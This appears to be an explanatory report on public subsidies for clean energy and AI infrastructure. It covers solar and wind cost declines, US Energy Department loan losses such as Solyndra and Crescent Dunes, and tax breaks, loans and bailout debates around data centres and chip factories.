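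That competition has been hard on the manufacturers. Rhodium Group, a research firm, says weak demand in China has squeezed their margins and pushed many of them to seek better prices abroad, but the United States and Europe have put up trade barriers. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reported that solar power, electric vehicles and other clean technologies added the equivalent of $2.1 trillion to China's economy in 2025, and forecast a harder year in 2026, especially for solar.

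Too much capacity can push prices below the full cost of production. Suppose a panel costs 12 cents per watt to make, of which 3 cents pays for a factory that already exists. At a price of 10 cents, the manufacturer loses money, but it would lose more by closing, because each watt sold brings in 1 cent more than the running costs. Buyers pay less, while the factory's shareholders and lenders bear the loss, possibly along with the taxpayers who helped fund it.

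Panel prices may therefore have fallen more in recent years than the cost of producing panels. Prices could rise again if enough factories close, whereas savings from better technology should last.

How much China still spends on subsidies is disputed. The OECD reported in June 2026 that Chinese firms receive far larger subsidies than firms elsewhere, especially in industries such as solar, wind and semiconductors. Chinese economists Zhu He and Guo Kai reply in Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* that China's new industries increasingly fund their growth from their own cash flow and shareholders.

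### Why wind followed a different path

Wind power has become cheaper much more slowly than solar power. Since 1990, the cost of solar panels and the cost of installing them have both fallen by about 12% a year, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, and the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen. Over 20 years, an annual fall of 12% cuts a cost by 92%, while a fall of 4% cuts it by 56%.

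The likely reason is size. Solar panels are small, standard products that factories have made cheaper through many minor improvements. Gerarden and colleagues explain that wind power improved mainly because turbines got bigger and caught more wind. Bigger turbines are also harder to transport and install, which may have cancelled out the savings from builders' growing experience. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect that if installation costs stay flat, wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never fall much below $35.

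Transport also affects who benefits from a subsidy. Panels are cheap to ship, so production moved to China, which could make them most cheaply. Turbines are so large that firms tend to build them near where they will stand, and trade is mostly in parts. Chinese turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones, but turbine production is still less concentrated in China than panel production is. A country that subsidises wind farms is therefore more likely to keep the manufacturing jobs than one that subsidises solar, but less likely to make the technology cheaper for the rest of the world.

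The uncertainty about learning also matters less for wind. The American wind credit scored 3.85 in Hahn and colleagues' study without any learning benefits, so it would still look worthwhile if subsidies had not reduced turbine prices at all.

### Rebates for buyers or help for new firms

Part of the cost of rooftop solar is the local work of designing and installing it. Bradt (2024), in *A Policy by Any Other Name*, studied Californian installers from 2008 to 2013, when the state was giving households cash rebates under a $2.2 billion programme. The programme aimed partly to build an industry that could survive without support.

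Installers learned from experience. A 1% increase in the number of systems a firm had installed cut its installation costs by 0.7% to 0.9%. Learning accounted for about $1.12 of the total fall of about $5 per watt in the average price over the period. Each system a firm installed also lowered a competitor's costs by 82% as much as one of the competitor's own. Workers may have taken their skills to new employers, or firms may have watched how others did the job.

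Despite this, the rebates increased the number of solar installations by only 4% and the number of installers by 9%. The effect is much smaller than the 51% in Gerarden's model, partly because Bradt modelled the removal of one state programme, while Gerarden modelled the removal of every major subsidy in the world.

Bradt then replaced the rebates in the model with payments to new installers. They attracted more firms, led to more installations and produced larger overall gains. Most of the industry's benefit from the rebates had gone to installers that would have been in business anyway, while the entry payments went to firms that were deciding whether to start. Tax credits have the same additionality problem when they go to wind farms that would have been built without them.

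Bradt's result covers only gains within California's solar market. It also applies to a local service with many small firms, where starting a business costs far less than building a panel factory. But it is consistent with the Chinese evidence that subsidising buyers is an indirect way to build an industry.

### When the world gains more than the country that pays

These estimates allow a rough test of whether the German programme broke even for the world. To break even, it had to lower prices enough that panels would have cost about 12% more without it, assuming that the market stayed at its 2009 size for ten years. Gerarden estimates that Germany accounted for 24% of the direct effect of subsidies on sales. If it accounted for the same share of their effect on prices, panels would have cost about 30% more without German subsidies, provided that subsidies sped up every kind of cost reduction.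 If subsidies affected only panel efficiency, panels would have cost less than 1% more.

The programme passes easily on the first assumption and falls far short on the second. The second is closer to a minimum than a best guess, since it leaves out larger factories and learning by doing. Both results are approximate, because they apply findings for 2010 to 2015 to a programme whose most expensive years came earlier. The programme probably paid back for the world, but the evidence is not strong enough to be sure.

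That case is much harder to make for Germany alone, because buyers in other countries got cheaper panels without paying any of the tariffs. A government that counts only the benefits to its own residents would therefore spend less on such a technology than is best for the world, unless other countries agreed to share the cost.

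## What did the United States lose by backing single firms and plants?

Tariffs and tax credits pay anyone who builds a qualifying plant, but the US Department of Energy lends to particular companies and projects, so its officials have to judge which ones will succeed. By February 2026 it had lost about $1.03 billion on these loans, or 2% of the money it had paid out, with about half of the loss from one company, Solyndra. Two earlier energy ventures, a nuclear reactor and a synthetic fuel programme, cost taxpayers more and produced less of lasting value.

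### Solyndra loses its advantage

Solyndra, a Californian start-up founded in 2005, made solar panels for the flat roofs of commercial buildings. Most manufacturers used flat sheets of silicon, but Solyndra put a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium inside glass tubes. The tubes could catch light from all sides, including light reflected off the roof. They also didn't need purified silicon, which was scarce because German and Spanish subsidies had raised demand for ordinary panels.

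At the height of the shortage in early 2008, silicon cost about $460 a kilogram, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Market Dynamics That May Have Contributed to Solyndra's Bankruptcy* (2011). An ordinary panel needed about 6.5 grams per watt, so its silicon cost nearly $3.00 per watt. At $50 a kilogram, the silicon cost about 33 cents per watt, which eliminated most of Solyndra's advantage. The price had already fallen to between $50 and $70 a kilogram by early 2009, before the Energy Department approved Solyndra's $535 million loan guarantee that September.

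Panel prices then fell from more than $3.50 per watt in 2008 to about $1.75 in 2010 and less than $1.20 in August 2011. Solyndra charged $3.24 and still lost money on every panel. Estimates of its production cost range from just over $4 per watt (Solar Industry's *A Cautionary Solar Story?*) to more than $6 (an analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service). The guaranteed loan paid for a new factory that could have cut the cost to $2.00 if everything had gone well, but by 2011 competitors were charging far less than that.

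### Warnings, a rescue and a loss of over $500 million

The law required the Energy Department to consult the Treasury before guaranteeing a loan. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Consultation on Solyndra Loan Guarantee Was Rushed* (2012), Treasury officials got about one day to review the Solyndra deal in March 2009 because the department wanted to announce it the next morning. They thought the project relied too heavily on debt and would have preferred a partial guarantee. One of them wrote afterwards, "The train really has left the station on this deal". Officials later told the auditors that a day had been long enough, but they kept no record of how the department dealt with their concerns.

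A partial guarantee might have made a difference, because a private lender with 20% of the money at risk would have had its own reason to check Solyndra's claims. After a four-year investigation, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) concluded that the company had given the government inaccurate and misleading information, and that the department had missed chances to notice. Solyndra had claimed $2.2 billion in orders, overstating them by at least $700 million, according to PV Tech's *Solyndra used misleading information to get US$500 million loan* (2015). The Washington Times reported that it had also exaggerated the extra price its panels could command by as much as 65%.

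By February 2011 Solyndra needed more money. It obtained a $75 million credit facility, and the department gave it longer to repay the guaranteed loan, according to PV Tech's *Solyndra closes US$75 million credit facility, restructures outstanding indebtedness*. The department also agreed that investors would get their new money back before the government recovered part of its own. Lenders often accept such terms in a rescue, because few people will put new money into a struggling company if older creditors get paid first. The decision prompted a congressional investigation, but it explains little of the final loss because it put only about $75 million plus interest ahead of taxpayers.

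Solyndra shut down in September 2011, laid off 1,100 people and filed for bankruptcy. The department had paid out $528 million by then, and its inspector general puts the loss at more than $500 million. Private investors, who had put in about $1 billion, also misjudged the company, although the guarantee may have encouraged some of the later ones.

### Abound Solar fails more cheaply

In December 2010 the Department of Energy guaranteed up to $400 million in loans to Abound Solar, which planned to make thin-film panels in Colorado and Indiana. A month later the department learned that Abound's panels were producing up to 15% less power than they should. The company's second-largest customer had returned $2.2 million worth of panels, and some could spark or catch fire, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Abound Solar Manufacturing,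 LLC* (2014).

The department stopped payments while it looked into the problems. An independent engineer thought Abound could solve them, but the department's own solar expert advised against paying out more until the company had tested its solutions for several months. The department resumed payments in April 2011 with the disagreement unresolved. When Abound missed its construction and financial targets that September, the department stopped paying permanently. The company went bankrupt in July 2012.

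Abound had received only about $70 million of its $400 million loan, whereas Solyndra had received nearly all of its loan. Paying in stages and stopping when a borrower missed a target saved taxpayers far more than any skill in choosing companies. The DOE Office of Inspector General still found serious weaknesses in the handling of Abound's loan. The official who monitored it had never managed a loan before. Before signing, staff had lowered the share of the loan they expected the government to recover in a default, from 38% to 8.3%, without telling the board that had recommended the loan. This raised the expected cost to taxpayers from $71 million to $96 million, almost a quarter of the sum guaranteed.

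The problem went beyond Abound. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department paid out loans from 2009 to 2013 without a fully developed system for monitoring them.

### What taxpayers lost on Crescent Dunes

Crescent Dunes is a 110-megawatt solar plant near Tonopah, Nevada. Its mirrors focus sunlight on a tower to heat molten salt, which can make steam for a turbine after dark. The government announced a $737 million loan guarantee for the plant three weeks after Solyndra's bankruptcy. The plant had a long-term contract to sell its power to the utility NV Energy, but its hot-salt tanks failed repeatedly, according to the bankruptcy news service ElevenFlo.

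The plant's owner first went bankrupt in 2020, owing the Energy Department about $425 million. The department agreed to a settlement that would recover $200 million, according to E&E News' *DOE touts deal to recoup $200M from failed solar project*. In March 2026, after a second bankruptcy, a court approved the plant's sale to a construction company for $7 million. The owner had approached 253 potential bidders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Nevada Solar Plant Taps Construction Business for Sale* (2026).

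Fox News' *Crescent Dunes solar plant sold for $7M with estimated $507M loss* puts the loss at more than twice what the official loan records support. According to the DOE Loan Programs Office's *Accelerating Portfolio Growth*, the department's total write-offs rose from $786 million to $1,018 million in the fiscal year of the settlement. That $232 million increase is close to the $225 million of debt left after the $200 million settlement. It is also consistent with PJ Media's *Green Graft* (2020), which reports up to $234.68 million in unpaid debt and adds other subsidies to reach a total public cost of as much as $510 million.

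Most of the remaining $275 million or so in the Fox estimate is probably a Treasury cash grant, from the stimulus scheme that also let wind developers take 30% of their costs upfront. A grant of that size would imply eligible costs of about $900 million, which is plausible for a plant that cost around $1 billion. Taxpayers paid for the grant, but they would have paid it even if the plant had worked perfectly, so it isn't a loss on the loan.

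The $7 million price doesn't measure the public loss either, because the department had settled its claim years earlier. The low price mainly hurts the plant's parent company, which had lent the plant $173 million.

### The results of the whole loan programme

By the end of February 2026 the department had issued $124.7 billion in loans and guarantees and paid out $50.9 billion, according to the DOE Office of Energy Dominance Financing's *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation*. Borrowers had paid back $17.6 billion in principal and paid $6.6 billion in interest.

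| End of | Paid out | Interest received | Losses | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $29.6bn | $3.3bn | $1.02bn | 3.4% |
| September 2023 | $33.3bn | $4.9bn | $1.03bn | 3.1% |
| September 2025 | $49.0bn | $6.2bn | $1.03bn | 2.1% |
| February 2026 | $50.9bn | $6.6bn | $1.03bn | 2.0% |

The loss rate fell after 2020 because the Department of Energy lent another $21 billion while total losses barely changed. Many of the newer loans haven't had time to fail. In January 2026 the department said it was restructuring, revising or eliminating more than $83 billion of loans and commitments made under President Biden. The programme now favours nuclear, coal and gas projects, partly to supply data centres, so its record with solar and car companies is a weak guide to future losses.

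Subtracting losses from interest overstates the programme's profit, because the department funds most of its loans with money borrowed from the Treasury, which has to pay interest to its own lenders. ClearPath, a group that supports the programme, claims a net gain for taxpayers, based on interest of 6.6% and losses of 1.1%. Both figures appear to be percentages of all the loans issued, nearly half of which the department had not yet paid out, and they leave out what the Treasury pays to borrow.

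To cover the $1.03 billion of losses, the government would need to keep about 16% of the $6.6 billion in interest after paying its own borrowing costs. If borrowers paid 4% on average, the Treasury would have to borrow at about 3.4% or less. This estimate leaves out staff and other administrative costs, which fees from borrowers only partly covered in the early years.

GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015) uses a better measure, the expected lifetime cost of each loan after counting repayments, interest, defaults and the government's borrowing costs. As of November 2014, these costs totalled $2.21 billion, or about 10% of the money paid out. The programme was therefore expected to lose money, but less than half of the roughly $4.6 billion that budget officials had originally set aside.

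The costs varied enormously by type of project:

| Type of project | Paid out | Expected lifetime cost | Cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel factories | $596m | $591m | 99% |
| Solar power plants | $9,641m | $1,163m | 12% |
| Wind farms | $1,580m | $31m | 2% |
| Geothermal plants | $473m | $50m | 11% |
| Other renewable energy projects | $409m | $40m | 10% |
| Nuclear plant | $1,725m | −$68m | −4% |
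| Vehicle makers | $7,281m | $404m | 6% |

The government expected to lose almost everything it had lent to solar panel factories. The factories had to compete with manufacturers around the world while prices were collapsing, partly because other governments were subsidising production. A power plant with a long-term contract is much less exposed to competition because its buyer has already agreed to a price.

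Five of the 34 loans had defaulted by then: two to solar manufacturers, two to carmakers and one to an energy storage company. None of those borrowers had a long-term contract to sell what they made, whereas GAO found no defaults among the 21 projects that had one. Crescent Dunes later showed that a contract's guaranteed price protects a project only if the plant can produce the electricity.

GAO estimated that the five defaults would cost $807 million. Adding $232 million for Crescent Dunes gives $1.04 billion, almost exactly the department's current figure for total losses. Nearly all of the losses therefore come from six borrowers.

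### Why a low loss rate doesn't prove that the loans were needed

A lender can keep its losses low by choosing borrowers that a bank would have accepted anyway. If the Energy Department did this for every loan, it would lose almost no money but would achieve little beyond saving its borrowers some interest.

The largest loan in the 2014 portfolio, almost $6 billion, went to Ford to develop more fuel-efficient vehicles. Ford proved a good risk, but federal fuel economy rules were tightening, so it would have had to do much of this work without the loan. Projects with 20-year sales contracts might also have gone ahead without federal loans, because the contracts that made the loans safer would also have reassured private lenders. But many of these loans date from just after the financial crisis, when private finance was unusually hard to get, so some of the plants probably did depend on them.

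Congress told the Department of Energy (DOE) to support innovative projects that struggle to find affordable private finance, but to lend only where there is a reasonable prospect of repayment. The DOE Loan Programs Office says it judges itself by whether losses stay within the budget for the risks it takes. This is a sensible test of lending, but it doesn't measure whether the projects would have gone ahead without the loans.

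The best evidence would come from comparing projects that narrowly won a loan with similar ones that narrowly missed out. If most of the rejected projects went ahead anyway, the loans changed little. The process for choosing projects is also in doubt. GAO warned in 2025 that the office could not be sure its reviews were selecting projects that served the programme's goals, because its guidance contained errors.

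### How many failures can a loan portfolio afford?

Suppose a government makes ten loans of $100 million. Each one that survives earns $10 million over its life, after the government's own borrowing costs, and each default loses $50 million. If n loans default, the result in millions of dollars is:

10 × (10 − n) − 50n = 100 − 60n

Each default costs $60 million, because the government loses $50 million of its money and the $10 million it would have earned.

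| Defaults | Net result |
|---|---|
| 0 | +$100m |
| 1 | +$40m |
| 2 | −$20m |
| 3 | −$80m |

The portfolio breaks even if about 1.7 in ten loans default. If each default lost $90 million instead, which is closer to what happened with Solyndra, one default would wipe out all the earnings from the other nine loans.

Venture capital funds can survive many more failures than lenders can because they own shares, so one big success can cover the losses on all the rest. A lender earns the same $10 million however well the borrower does.

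### Tesla's loan and the shares the government never got

In January 2010 the department lent Tesla $465 million to build electric cars and their parts in California. Tesla was then a small company and had almost run out of money about a year earlier. It repaid the loan in May 2013, nine years early, according to *Tesla Automotive Repaid $465 Million Government Loan* (2013).

The contract did give the government a chance to share in Tesla's success. Tesla's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission describe a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, that covered about 3.1 million shares, nearly all at $7.54 each. The department could not use it until December 2018, and the number of shares it could then buy each quarter depended on how much of the loan Tesla still owed. The warrant expired when Tesla repaid the full loan in 2013.

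Tesla's shares were trading at around $90 that month. A warrant without those restrictions would have been worth about $255 million, roughly half of what taxpayers lost on Solyndra. By December 2018 the shares were at about $350, and the same warrant would have brought in a little over $1 billion, about as much as the whole loan programme has lost.

The second figure relies on hindsight, since the government might have sold much earlier. Tesla might also have refused the loan, or borrowed less, if the warrant had remained valid after repayment. But the terms rewarded Tesla for repaying quickly, which protected taxpayers against a default and left them no share of the gains. Mazzucato uses this outcome to argue for public stakes in subsidised companies.

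### A reactor, synthetic fuels and giant wind turbines

Some of the government's earlier energy projects failed on a larger scale. Congress authorised the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee in 1970. A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, which would have been valuable if uranium had become scarce and expensive. Uranium prices did not rise as the reactor's supporters had predicted. The reactor's estimated cost grew from $400 million in 1971 to more than $4 billion in 1983, when Congress stopped paying for it. By then taxpayers had spent $1.7 billion without getting a reactor, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to end energy subsidies.

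The Synthetic Fuels Corporation also depended on a price forecast. Congress created it in 1980, when oil was expensive, to help private companies make fuel from coal, oil shale and tar sands. Then the price of oil fell, and companies no longer wanted to invest their own money in the projects. Congress closed the corporation in 1986 after it had spent about $2 billion of an initial $20 billion. The need for private partners probably saved taxpayers a lot of money, because projects stalled when companies lost interest.

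The United States chose to start with very large wind turbines. From the mid-1970s, NASA managed a federal programme in which large companies such as Boeing and General Electric designed a series of them. One 2-megawatt machine in North Carolina made so much noise that neighbours complained, and it ran for only a few years. Boeing's later models produced 2.5 and 3.2 megawatts, but none of the designs led to a successful commercial turbine.

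Danish manufacturers, several of which had made farm machinery, started with turbines of roughly 20 to 55 kilowatts. From 1979 the Danish government paid part of the price of any model that had passed checks at a national test station. Buyers chose among competing designs, and owners shared information about breakdowns. The manufacturers fixed the faults and gradually made their turbines bigger, reaching about 500 kilowatts in the early 1990s.

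The historian Matthias Heymann estimates that the American government spent about twenty times as much on wind research as the Danish government from 1975 to 1988, yet Danish companies came to dominate the early world market. One reason is that small machines offer more chances to learn. A Danish company could build about 45 turbines of 55 kilowatts for the same capacity as one 2.5-megawatt turbine, and use what broke in the first ones to improve the later ones. The Danish government also didn't have to guess which design would succeed, because its subsidy was open to any approved turbine.

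### Why failing projects survive

Clinch River lasted 12 years, even though its estimated cost rose by three-quarters within a year of the first estimate. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll explain why such projects are hard to stop. They studied six federal programmes to develop commercial technology, including Clinch River, synthetic fuels and the space shuttle.

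A new project usually starts with research, which is fairly cheap and employs few people. Politicians want visible results before the next election, so they push for a large demonstration plant before the technology is ready. Construction then brings contracts and jobs to many congressional districts. Cost problems tend to emerge at about this time, when cancelling the project would hurt identifiable companies and workers but spread the savings thinly across all taxpayers. Support in Congress therefore depends more on where the money goes than on whether the technology works.

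Clinch River fits this account well. Howard Baker, a Tennessee senator who was majority leader in the project's final years, defended it. Politics can also end good projects. Cohen and Noll judged that only one of the six programmes, on communications satellites, had clearly been worth its cost, and the government cancelled it after companies objected to the competition. A programme to develop solar panels was making good progress when the Reagan administration cut its budget.

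The theory fits loans to private companies less well. Solyndra had to sell its panels at market prices and ran out of money within two years of getting its guarantee, whereas Clinch River didn't depend on sales. But officials can still choose badly. In *When Uncle Sam Turns Venture Capitalist, What Could Go Wrong?* (Varney, 2026), the economist Steven Kaplan argues that governments have worse information than private investors, choose for political reasons and don't pay officials according to results. Varney's main example is Ascend Elements, a battery recycler that went bankrupt in April 2026, costing taxpayers nearly $320 million.

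### A few cheap successes that paid for the rest

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reached a more favourable verdict in *Energy Research at DOE: Was It Worth It?* (2001), a review of federal research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels from 1978 to 2000. It found that the efficiency projects it reviewed had produced net economic benefits of about $30 billion, in 1999 prices, while the whole efficiency programme had cost about $7 billion.

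Most of that benefit came from three modest projects, on refrigerator compressors, electronic controls for fluorescent lights, and window coatings that keep heat in. Fossil fuel research did less well. From 1978 to 1986, when much of the money went to synthetic fuels, the research cost about $6 billion and produced $3.4 billion of benefits. From 1986 to 2000, it cost $4.5 billion and produced $7.4 billion.

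The review and Cohen and Noll's book conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different kinds of spending. Cohen and Noll mostly studied large programmes that gained political support as they grew. The three big successes in the review were small enough to cancel without much opposition, and companies could use the results in products they already sold. A government can afford many failures among such projects, because a failed compressor design costs far less than an abandoned reactor.

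The $30 billion also depends on how much sooner federal research brought each technology to market. The committee generally assumed that industry would have introduced it five years later without that research. If the delay had been only one year, the benefits would have been about $6 billion, slightly less than the cost of the efficiency programme.

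## What public support does AI receive, and would it be built anyway?

The United States supports AI mainly by taxing data centres and chip factories less, and by lending money for the power plants and transmission lines that supply them. Technology companies would probably build most of the data centres somewhere in the country without this help, because the largest of them have hundreds of billions of dollars a year to spend. Chip factories are the most likely to need the help, since companies could build many of them abroad.

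### Tax relief for data centres

Many states let data centres buy equipment without paying sales tax. Where the tax is 6%, a company that buys $100 million of servers saves $6 million, and saves again each time it replaces them. In a 2025 column for Blaze Media, Horowitz lists ten states with sweeping tax breaks for data centres. He writes that Alabama exempts data centres from sales, property and income taxes for up to 30 years in return for as few as 20 jobs.

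These exemptions usually have no cap on their total cost, as was the case with Spain's solar tariff before 2008. Good Jobs First, which tracks and criticises corporate subsidies, reported in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that Texas raised its forecast of one year's cost from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that the state's exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

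Local governments lose money too, because the exemptions that state legislators write also cover the local share of the sales tax, according to AI Now Institute's *Economic Development*. The mayor of Phoenix has spoken out against Arizona's exemption.

Federal help is less visible. The 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment in the year they buy it. In *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators*, the AI Now Institute calls on Congress to end this rule. Without the rule, companies could still deduct the cost over several years, so they gain only by paying tax later. Deducting $10 billion of servers immediately saves $2.1 billion at the 21% corporate tax rate. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save about $1.9 billion, discounted at 5%. The faster deduction is therefore worth about $190 million, or roughly 2% of the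 servers' cost. Most other business equipment gets the same treatment.

American data centres are also exempt from a 25% tariff on semiconductors. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that by late August 2026 the government had not published a review, due on July 1, that could end the exemption. Because the government itself created this cost, the exemption is a benefit only relative to buyers who pay the tariff.

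### The chip-factory credit and its deadline

Section 48D of the tax code provides an investment tax credit for factories that make chips or chip-making equipment. Congress created it in the CHIPS Act of 2022 at a rate of 25% and raised it to 35% in 2025, so a company that spends $10 billion on an eligible factory now gets $3.5 billion back. To qualify, it must start construction by December 31, 2026.

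Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill on November 19, 2026, to extend the deadline by five years. It is still before the Senate Finance Committee, whose leaders from both parties said in August that they wanted an extension. Both senators represent states with large chip factories, according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site. Intel's former chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, wants the credit to last until 2032. He argues that a long guarantee attracts more investment than a higher rate for a short time, because factories take years to plan.

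Supporters also want the credit to cover more. In *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), ITIF, a think tank that favours government support for technology, asks Congress to include chip design. An industry association has asked for materials, gases and chemicals to be included as well.

Opponents have started calling the credit a subsidy for AI. In a Cato Institute post, *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, Michel (2026) argues that letting Section 48D expire is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising data centres. The label is only partly right, because the credit goes to chip makers and helps data centres only if those companies lower their prices or produce more. Data centres can also fill their servers with chips from Taiwan that never earned the credit, and many chips from subsidised factories go into cars and phones.

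### Land, permits and power

The Trump administration has offered federal land for private data centres. Horowitz calls this a giveaway at taxpayers' expense, but the size of any subsidy depends on how far the rent falls below the market rate. A company that pays the full rate gets only a convenient site. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that two senators from Oregon tried to ban data centres on public land by amending the bill in November 2026, but the Senate passed it without the ban.

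President Trump signed that bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on December 3. Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over its federal environmental review, down from six years. Only people who commented during the review can sue, and a court that finds a flaw can send the review back to the agency but can't cancel the approval (Joule Post, *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days*, 2026). The law gives companies no money, but it lowers the risk that a court will halt a half-built project, and it leaves neighbours with less power to challenge one. It covers pipelines, transmission lines and public transport as well as data centres.

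Federal energy loans are the largest direct use of public money to support AI. According to the AI Now Institute, the Energy Department has backed a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft's data centres. In July 2026 the department finalised a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas, where data centres are increasing demand for power (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). The government also plans to lend $17.5 billion for reactors, with the same justification.

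A finalised loan may not have been paid out yet. Borrowers also have to repay these loans, so the cost to taxpayers should be much lower than the headline sums unless a large project fails.

| Support | Status in December 2026 | Size |
|---|---|---|
| State sales-tax exemptions | Law in many states; companies claim them every year | $928m in Virginia in fiscal 2023 |
| Immediate deduction for equipment | Federal law | About 2% of the equipment's cost |
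| Chip-factory credit (Section 48D) | Law, if construction starts by December 31, 2026 | 35% of eligible costs |
| Five-year extension of Section 48D | Bill in committee | 35% of eligible costs |
| Faster permits | Law since December 3, 2026 | No direct payment |
| Federal land | Administration policy | Depends on the rent |
| Three Mile Island restart | Federal loan | $1bn |
| Texas transmission lines | Loan finalised in July 2026 | $3.26bn |
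| Reactors | Planned federal lending | $17.5bn |
| Section 48D for data centres | OpenAI's 2025 request; not law | 35% of eligible costs |
| Loan guarantees for AI data centres | OpenAI withdrew the idea in 2025 | None |
| Public stakes in AI companies | Proposal | Not settled |

### OpenAI asks for a tax credit and disowns a guarantee

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, asking the government to extend the Section 48D tax credit to AI data centres, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. OpenAI argued that broadening the credit would "lower the effective cost of capital, de-risk early investment, and unlock private capital". It also asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for manufacturers that supply the industry, but not for its own data centres.

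The letter drew little attention until OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke at a conference on November 5. Friar said a government "backstop" could help attract the huge investment that AI needs, because nobody knows how long the chips in a data centre will stay useful. Lenders worry about this because they may be left with chips that few people want if a borrower defaults after four years. A federal guarantee would have moved that risk to taxpayers.

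Friar withdrew the idea within hours. "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point," she wrote, according to AFP. She said she had meant that government and industry should both help build industrial capacity.

The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. His denial was consistent with the letter, but it did not withdraw the request for a tax credit.

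The White House refused as well. David Sacks, then its adviser on AI, wrote on November 6 that "there will be no federal bailout for AI", and that if one leading company failed, others would take its place. A day later, unnamed officials said a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

The guarantee caused the uproar, but the tax credit would have been worth more to OpenAI. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre and a guarantee cuts its interest rate by 2 percentage points. It saves $200 million a year, or $2 billion over ten years. A 35% credit on the same $10 billion would give it up to $3.5 billion as soon as the data centre opened, with nothing to repay. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), a hostile commentary,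 rightly calls the credit the more ambitious request.

### The argument over bailouts and public stakes in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out of the plan. The government had already done this with a chipmaker in August 2025, when it took about 10% of Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised.

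A donated stake is the opposite of a subsidy, because the company gives something to the public. A stake that the government buys does give the company money, and buying one in a crisis could amount to a rescue. By autumn people were discussing stakes and bailouts together, including Kyrylenko (2026) in a right-wing magazine article, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*. Kyrylenko objects that government stakes would concentrate more power in Washington.

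Critics on the left oppose a bailout just as strongly. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) urge Democrats not to rescue the industry if it collapses. In October, Congress began to look into credits for one of Meta's data centres. Wu (2026), in *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny*, links this scrutiny to a voter backlash against AI construction. *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports a poll in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

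The permitting bill became part of this argument in November. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, published in The Nation before the House vote, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) concede that the bill doesn't charge taxpayers for a rescue, but they call it a "covert bailout". They borrow a distinction that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. An overt bailout gives a struggling company cash or credit guarantees, while a covert one helps it through looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competitors.

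"Bailout" is too strong a word for this law, which covers every large project that needs a federal environmental review. Most of the companies that benefit are not in distress, and the law's sponsors say it will make data centres pay for the energy they use. Heatmap News argues that the bill gives data centres some help but is not an unqualified gift to them.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer give another, more worrying example. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, eased the rules for some bonds backed by data centres. This makes the debt easier to sell to investors throughout the financial system. The change costs taxpayers nothing today, but if borrowers default, more banks and pension funds will ask the government for help.

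In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) turns from tax breaks to bailouts, also warning of a taxpayer-backed rescue in 2027 and blaming Republicans for leading the way. These arguments concern a possible bailout, and nobody can yet measure what it would cost.

### Public computing in other countries

Several governments fund computing directly instead of giving tax breaks to the companies that own it. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Britain is expanding the public computers its researchers can use for AI, and has promised £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. India approved about $1.25 billion for AI in 2024, part of which subsidizes chip rental for start-ups and researchers.

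China supports the whole supply chain. According to Gelsinger's figures, reported by 박, the third phase of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has about $47.5 billion, more than the $39 billion the CHIPS Act provided for manufacturing. Some Chinese local governments also cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips.

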